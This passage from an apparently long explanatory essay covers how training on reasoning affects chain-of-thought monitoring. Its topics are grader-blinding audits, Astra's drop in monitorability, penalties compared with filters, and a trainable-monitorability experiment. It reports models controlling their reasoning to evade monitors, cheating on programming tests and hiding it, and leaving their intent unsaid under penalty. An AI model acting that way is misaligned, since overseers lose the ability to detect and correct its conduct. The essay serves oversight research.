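|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 8% | 99.98% | 36 |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 1.5% | 78% | 199 |
| Earlier error in Opus 4.6 | 0.01% | 1% | About 30,000 |

The share for the earlier Opus 4.6 error is an upper limit, so an auditor would need to read at least 30,000 inputs. The last column is approximately 3 divided by the share. By the same rule, if an auditor reads 100 inputs and finds no fault, a fault could still affect up to about 3% of episodes, at 95% confidence. An auditor at OpenAI could easily have read 100 inputs and missed the error in GPT-5.4 Thinking.

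A program can do most of the work of checking 30,000 inputs. It can insert a different random string into the reasoning of each test episode and search the grader's input for that string. This finds reasoning that code has copied word for word, but misses reasoning that another model has summarised first. The comparison of inputs would catch the summarised reasoning.

Sampling from every environment helps even more, because errors of this kind usually come from one environment's code and so affect many of its episodes and none elsewhere. If one of a run's 500 environments exposes the reasoning every time, reading one grader input from each environment will find it, however few episodes that environment contributes. If the code exposes the reasoning only in some modes, such as after a failed tool call, the auditor needs a sample from each mode.

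Redwood also suggests concentrating some of the audit on especially influential parts of training, such as the end. If an error affects 0.01% of all episodes, and those episodes all fall in the last 1% of the run, it affects 1% of the episodes there. Checking about 300 inputs from that part gives a 95% chance of catching it.

### Why the tests have to come before training

An audit after training can show that an error occurred, but it can't remove whatever the model learned from it. The error Anthropic found in Mythos Preview had already occurred in the training of two earlier models. Redwood thinks noticing it then should have taken a few person-hours, and building a process to catch faulty environments fairly reliably should have taken a couple of person-weeks. These are an outsider's estimates, but that much labor would cost little compared with retraining a leading model.

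Evidence gathered late is also weaker. If a grader has penalised admissions of cheating for months and the model has stopped making them, its scores on recent episodes will closely match a blind grader's, because the text they would have disagreed about is gone. The comparison works best on episodes from before the exposure, or on episodes with admissions added by hand.

Redwood notes that before the first training run, a team may not yet have a representative sample of its environments, so it can't draw 100 random episodes from the mixture it will eventually use. It can still test each new environment when adding it. An older model can write the test episodes, because which model wrote the reasoning seldom affects whether the code exposes it. The team needs to rerun the tests whenever anyone changes the code of an environment, a grader or the program that assembles the grader's input.

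Programs other than graders may also read the reasoning. Anthropic lists as one other exception to its practice that filters with access to the chain of thought selected some of the transcripts from earlier models that it used for supervised training. A test that looks only at rewards would miss such a filter. The tester can use the same intervention there, changing the reasoning and checking whether the filter still keeps the transcript.

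### OpenAI's guidelines and the decline in Astra's monitorability

On 29 September 2026 OpenAI published guidelines for safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that a training run is acceptably safe. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, one guideline is that automated graders should not be able to see a model's step-by-step reasoning, so that models don't learn to evade people who monitor it. The guidelines cover reinforcement learning, not deployment. They also recommend storing agents' transcripts so that nobody can alter them later. An audit of past grader inputs would need the same kind of records.

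OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" in a passage quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. By November, it was describing them as a process it had introduced. OpenAI also says in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it evaluates monitorability during training and before deployment.

Outsiders may soon be able to check some of this. In November OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors. One of them, Apollo Research, will examine the claim that training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers' controls. Apollo will have access to relevant training data and records and plans to publish a report on training incentives, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but not to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable.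 This would partly address Redwood's complaint that too much of the earlier evidence rested on trust.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September, reports that the model is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra is better at controlling its chain of thought and less likely to include incriminating information in it. According to The Stack's *Chief Scientist warns over "unchecked alien intelligence"*, the model's system card calls the decrease in monitorability "substantial".

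In one of its tests, OpenAI asks a model to change its reasoning in a specified way and counts how often it complies. When the chain of thought was 750 to 1,250 tokens long, GPT-5.5 Thinking complied in 1.7% of cases, GPT-5.6 Sol in 16.1% and Astra in 60.9%, according to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’*. Some of Astra's successful simulated attacks contained only tool calls and no reasoning tokens, so a monitor that reads the chain of thought would have nothing to read.

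OpenAI notes that these findings come largely from tests in which it instructed the model to evade monitoring. It found no sign of hidden messages in ordinary-looking reasoning. Overall, Astra broke security and safety restrictions less often than GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI still takes the trend seriously and wants to be able to audit models without relying on their chain of thought.

The overview gives no cause for the decline, and nothing OpenAI has published there connects it to the accidental grading of earlier models. In November, OpenAI staff reported a broader investigation in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026). They measured how well a model can solve problems without writing out its reasoning and how well it can control the reasoning it does write. Both abilities tend to make monitoring harder. Models that had learned to predict text better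 in pretraining were better at solving problems without written reasoning, and some architectural changes also improved this ability. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models could increase a model's control over its written reasoning.

The researchers call both measures imperfect proxies for monitorability, but they expect more intelligent models to be harder to monitor through their reasoning. Keeping graders blind to the reasoning can't prevent the part of this decline that comes from pretraining and architecture, because both take effect before any grader has scored an episode.

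## Choosing between isolating, penalising and filtering

Withholding a model's reasoning from the grader does not correct reasoning that is false, offensive or unreadable. To address such text, a developer can penalise it during training, remove it from the data the model imitates, or hide it from readers. These methods differ in how they affect the model's weights and in how much people can later learn from the text.

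### One model, four treatments

Suppose a model answers a prompt with "A" or "B", each half the time, and the developer doesn't want "A". A penalty gives a reward of −1 for "A" and 0 for "B". If *p* is the probability of "A", the expected reward is −*p*, and its gradient with respect to the logit for "A" is −*p*(1 − *p*) = −0.25. A step of size 1 lowers *p* from 0.50 to 0.44.

To filter the training data, the developer deletes every example of "A". All the remaining examples contain "B", so the gradient on the logit is −*p* = −0.5. The same step lowers the probability to 0.38, and further training drives it towards 0. This works only if some examples of "B" remain for that prompt. Otherwise the model gets no training on that prompt and still outputs "A" about half the time.

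The penalty and the data filter differ most when a habit is firmly established. At *p* = 0.99 the model almost never samples the alternative, so the penalty's gradient is only about −0.01, while the data filter's is −0.99.

A display filter hides every "A" in the finished text. Isolation only stops a chosen objective from training the words, so it changes neither the probability of "A" nor what is displayed.

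| Method | What changes in the weights | What the reader sees | What evidence is lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty of 1 on "A" | Gradient of −0.25 on the logit | "A" less and less often | Whether the reason for saying "A" has gone, or only the word |
| "A" removed from imitation data | Gradient of −0.5, driving the probability towards 0 | "A" less and less often | What the model would have said after training on all the data |
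| Display filter | Nothing | Never "A" | Every "A" for the reader, nothing for a developer who keeps the raw text |
| Isolation | Nothing from the isolated objective | "A" half the time | Nothing |

Suppose a model sometimes admits that it copied the expected test outputs into its program, and a penalty reduces the rate of these admissions from 50% to 5%. The model may be copying less or admitting less, and we can't tell which from its words. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) reports that penalising flagged reasoning can lead a model to leave its intent unsaid.

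### When a display filter starts to train the model

A display filter doesn't change the model's weights, but training on the outputs it accepted does. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) describes such training as a form of imitation in which each output's weight depends on its reward, and rejected outputs have a weight of 0. In the example, an accepted "B" has a reward of 1 and a rejected "A" has a reward of 0. The gradient on the logit for "A" is 0.5 × (−0.5) = −0.25 when averaged over everything the model wrote, the same as with the penalty. It is −0.5 when averaged over only the accepted outputs, the same as when "A" is deleted from the imitation data.

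An imperfect filter also selects for text that it can't recognise. Suppose 40% of a model's outputs contain "A" in plain form, another 10% contain it in a roundabout form, and the filter recognises only the plain form. The roundabout form then appears in about 17% of the accepted outputs, and a new model that imitates them perfectly will produce it at that rate instead of 10%, without the filter ever flagging it.

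People's choices can act as a filter too. When an image generator offers several pictures, the one the user picks may end up in the next generator's training data. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) assumes that a user picks an output with a probability proportional to *e*^*r*, where *r* is how much the user likes it. If there are many outputs to choose from, each round of retraining multiplies an output's probability by *e*^*r* and then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. If *r* is 1 for "B" and 0 for "A", the share of "A" falls from 50% to 27%, then 12%, then 5%. With only two outputs to choose from, the first round lowers it to 38%.

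Ferbach and colleagues prove that, when there are many choices, *t* rounds give the same result as reinforcement learning from human feedback with a KL penalty of strength 1/*t*. Mixing fixed reference data into every round limits the drift but doesn't prevent it. The result assumes a model that can fit its training data exactly, so it will hold only roughly for real models. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026) lists amplified bias as the main risk when people's preferences stay fixed. For preferences that change along with the model, the paper also lists drifting preferences and a loss of diversity.

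The Chinese company DeepSeek used a filter of this kind on written reasoning. According to DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a partly trained model's output was sometimes chaotic and hard to read, so the company discarded reasoning that contained mixed languages, long paragraphs or blocks of code. It also discarded responses with incorrect answers, then trained on the roughly 600,000 reasoning samples that remained. This suited DeepSeek, which wanted readable reasoning, but a developer who trains on such a collection can't claim that nobody selected the reasoning for how it looked.

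### How a ban affected what a model could report

Training a model to avoid certain words can make it worse at reporting that it avoids them. In *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?*, Agarwal (2026) trained the 8-billion-weight Llama 3.1 to write recipes without garlic, butter, heavy cream, soy sauce or sugar. One version learned to imitate the original model's recipes, in which a program had replaced each banned ingredient with a substitute. Another learned through GRPO, with a reward equal to the share of the five ingredients it left out, so each banned ingredient in the recipe lowered the reward by 0.2. Neither version's training prompts mentioned the ban.

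Agarwal then asked each model four kinds of question about 100 dishes that were not in the training data. The figures for the trained models are averages over three training runs.

| Measure | Original model | Imitation | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves out all five when asked what it would use | 4% | 90% | 92% |
| Names at least one when asked what a chef would use | 93% | 36% | 14% |
| Banned ingredients it lists as ones it would avoid, out of 5 | 0.48 | 0.16 | 0.07 |
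| Names at least one when told it learned to avoid some | 65% | 19% | 19% |

Both methods enforced the ban about equally well, but the penalty did more damage to what the model would say about other cooks. Agarwal's explanation is that the reward depended only on the absence of five words, so the model learned to suppress them in any context. Imitating recipes may also have preserved some of the model's ordinary cooking knowledge, because the recipes contained a good deal of it. The reward scored only recipes, so it must have affected the model's answers about itself and about chefs through the shared weights.

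The original model had no ban to report, so its 0.48 in the third row measures only how readily it wrote those words in such a list. The trained models usually avoided all five ingredients but named almost none of them, which is the more informative result.

Agarwal tried two remedies, and neither fixed the problem. The first rewarded the model for leaving the ingredients out when the question was about the model and for including them when it was about a chef. The two rewards pushed on the same words in opposite directions, and the model ended up including the banned ingredients almost everywhere, with only 3% of its answers leaving out all five. The second remedy added 20 examples that stated the whole ban, which made up about 2% of the imitation data. The third measure stayed at 0.16, but the fourth rose to 43%, so the examples helped with one way of asking.

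Agarwal argues that the trained models still have access to the ban, because a model could predict, when asked directly, which ingredients it would use. Its predictions were right 87.8% of the time, against 77.4% for always guessing each ingredient's more common outcome. But the model tested used garlic in 81% of its recipes, so it can't have been one of the models that followed the ban. The study also covers only one small model and one harmless subject, with a single wording for each question. It shows that a ban can make a model's account of the ban worse, but not how often this happens with safety training.

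### Filtering when the labels are wrong

A developer has to find "A" before removing it from training data. Shilov and colleagues tested whether ordinary data filtering or their gradient masking copes better with text that the labels miss. Their gradient masking confines unwanted knowledge to a region of the model, which they later delete.

Leakage measures how much a model learns from unwanted text that the labels missed. It is the amount of unwanted text that would teach an ordinarily trained model as much, divided by the amount the labels missed. A data filter has a leakage of 1 by definition, because the model trains normally on everything the filter misses. In the experiment with English and Spanish stories, gradient masking had a leakage of 0.005 to 0.02 with up to 40% of the Spanish text unlabelled. If the labels miss 1,000 documents, filtering therefore leaves the effect of all 1,000,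 while masking leaves the effect of about 5 to 20. Spanish text mostly updated the region set aside for it even without a mask, which is consistent with absorption.

When the labels missed 1% of the Spanish text, the masked model finished training only about as good at English as the filtered model had been 80% of the way through. But filtering could remove Spanish as well as masking did only when the labels found all of it, which is hard in practice. Shilov and colleagues cite a classifier that finds 98% of hazardous biology text, but only 44% of what it flags is hazardous, so using it discards more than 8% of the training data.

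They also tried to remove biology from a model trained on Wikipedia, where each article had one topic label. A weak filter removed only the biology articles. A strict one also removed articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment, since an article about medicine, for example, can contain a lot of biology. The table shows how much less computation an ordinary model would need to reach the same performance on each kind of text.

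| Method | Biology, to be removed | Related topics, to be kept | Other topics, to be kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak filter | 95–96% | 7% | −10% |
| Strict filter | 95–96% | 67% | −15% |
| Gradient masking | 99% | 38% | 5–6% |

The negative figures mean the filtered models did better than an ordinary model, because the saved computation went to other topics. Masking removed the most biology. It lost less related knowledge than the strict filter but more than the weak one.

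Masking was also about as hard to undo as filtering. When the researchers retrained the models on biology, the masked model and the strictly filtered model each needed 92 million tokens to catch up with an ordinary model, and the weakly filtered one needed 85 million. A model whose knowledge of biology they had suppressed only after training needed 13 million.

Masking performed better in these experiments when labels were unreliable. If the unwanted text always carries a recognisable marker, such as a fixed heading, filtering is enough and takes less work. But the experiments measured only how well a model predicts text, which is an indirect measure of what it can do.

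### The costs of leaving text uncorrected

Text that no training objective corrects can be false, harmful or useless. In August 2025, OpenAI released two open models without putting direct training pressure on their chains of thought. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) warns that the reasoning can contain invented content and language that doesn't meet OpenAI's safety policies. It advises developers not to show the reasoning to users without filtering or summarising it first.

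DeepSeek's R1-Zero shows how readability can suffer. Its reward depended only on whether the final answer was correct and whether the reasoning was between the right tags. During training, its score on the 2024 AIME mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, but its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. For the later R1 model, DeepSeek added a reward for the share of words in the intended language, which made the reasoning more readable but the model slightly worse at its tasks.

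*Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* reports that R1, R1-Zero and QwQ often wrote nonsensical phrases and random words before giving a coherent answer. Some of this may have come from how the hosting provider ran the model. *R1 CoT illegibility revisited* repeats the R1 experiment with a different provider. The average illegibility score was 2.30 instead of 4.30, and no example scored above 5, whereas 29.4% had scored above 7 in the original. It therefore makes sense to try another provider before attributing unreadable reasoning to training.

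Readable reasoning can also mislead. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) asked models questions such as "Is X bigger than Y?" and, separately, "Is Y bigger than X?" The models sometimes answered yes to both or no to both, and gave a plausible argument each time. The prompts contained no artificial bias that would explain this.

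Removing the pressure to please also doesn't make a model's statements true. Suppose "A" now means that an object is red, 90% of the objects are red, and the isolated model says "A" half the time whatever it sees. It will be right half the time. A model that always said "A" would be right 90% of the time, though its words would carry no information about any particular object. Someone has to train the model against known answers to make its words depend on what it sees.

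The isolated model also learned its habit of saying "A" half the time, usually from pretraining or from examples it imitated. DeepSeek designed some of the example reasoning that R1 imitated to have short paragraphs, a natural conversational tone and no technical formatting, and to begin by considering what the user needs. People then checked the results. Someone who finds R1's thoughts candid may partly be responding to a style that DeepSeek chose.

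### Matching the method to the aim

Isolation suits a developer who wants to use a model's words as evidence about the model. The developer should isolate the words from objectives that would reward a convenient answer, such as the task reward, but can still train them with an objective that rewards accuracy. The question decoder for the exploring agent was trained this way.

A display filter is enough to protect readers. OpenAI suggests using a separate model to summarise or clean up the reasoning, so that users see acceptable text and the original reasoning stays free of strong supervision.

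To stop a behaviour, it is better to change the reward for the behaviour than the reward for mentioning it. For example, if a test accepts copied outputs, fixing the test removes the reward for copying, whether or not the model's output mentions it. To remove knowledge instead of behaviour, a developer can filter the data if the labels are good, or mask gradients if they aren't.

Some researchers want to deliberately train the reasoning to be more useful to a monitor. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, reward a chain of thought for how much it reveals about the output that follows. Suppose the program samples two chains of thought for a prompt, and the output written after the first has a probability of 0.8 given the first chain and 0.2 given the second. The average is 0.5, so the reward for the first chain is log(0.8/0.5) = 0.47, divided by the number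 of tokens in the output. If the output were equally likely after both chains, the reward would be 0. No monitor takes part in the training, so the model doesn't learn what a particular monitor looks for.

The model could earn this reward by inventing a private code, so a second objective limits how far its output can move from what the original model would have written after the same chain of thought. A mask applies the first objective only to the reasoning tokens and the second only to the output tokens. As with other token masks, both objectives still train the same weights.

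Anwar and colleagues tested the method on a model that had learned to cheat on programming tests and hide it from a monitor. Before the method was applied, the model cheated 86% of the time and the monitor caught 1.4% of the cheating. Afterwards, the model cheated 27% of the time, and the monitor caught 37% of the cheating and wrongly flagged 3.9% of the other solutions. Without the second objective, the monitor caught 55% of the cheating but its false alarm rate was 20%. That version also produced fewer programs that were actually correct, 21% compared with 49% for the full method.

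The method worked less well on a model whose reasoning had become less informative after training to shorten it. Anwar and colleagues say they recovered "most or all of the lost monitorability", but for this model the average recovery was 56% on one set of science questions, 42% on a broader exam and 24% on competition mathematics. They also concede that no training objective can guarantee that a model won't learn to manipulate its reasoning. A developer who uses this method gives up protecting the text from the training objective in exchange for reasoning that may be easier to monitor, and should disclose this.

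### Combining methods without undoing the isolation

A developer can combine isolation with a display filter by saving the raw text before filtering it and keeping the filter's decisions out of later training. The records should show which outputs the filter changed or rejected, so that nobody later trains on the accepted ones without knowing that the filter selected them.

User ratings are easier to overlook. Suppose a summariser turns the raw reasoning into a few polite sentences, and users rate the whole response. If the program uses those ratings to reward the original model, reasoning that produces a pleasant summary gets a higher reward. The policy gradient then trains the raw reasoning, even though no user has read it. Using the ratings to train only the summariser, which has its own weights, avoids this. If the original model needs ratings too, they should come from people who saw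 only the answer.

When training R1, DeepSeek scored helpfulness on the final summary alone, to interfere less with the reasoning. It scored harmlessness on the whole response, reasonably wanting to find harmful content anywhere in it, so the harmlessness reward could still interfere with the reasoning. A developer who wants both readable evidence and a safe product could instead apply the harmlessness reward only to the answer and rely on the display filter for the reasoning. That reward would still affect the reasoning indirectly, through the text term and the shared weights.

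Counting how often the raw text contains "A" is a simple check on the whole arrangement. With 10,000 samples before a round of training and 10,000 after it, on the same prompts, chance changes a rate of 50% by about 0.7 percentage points. A drop of 2 points or more suggests that something is training the words. The cause may be a filter, a rating or drift from shared weights, and rerunning the round without each of them in turn will help identify it.
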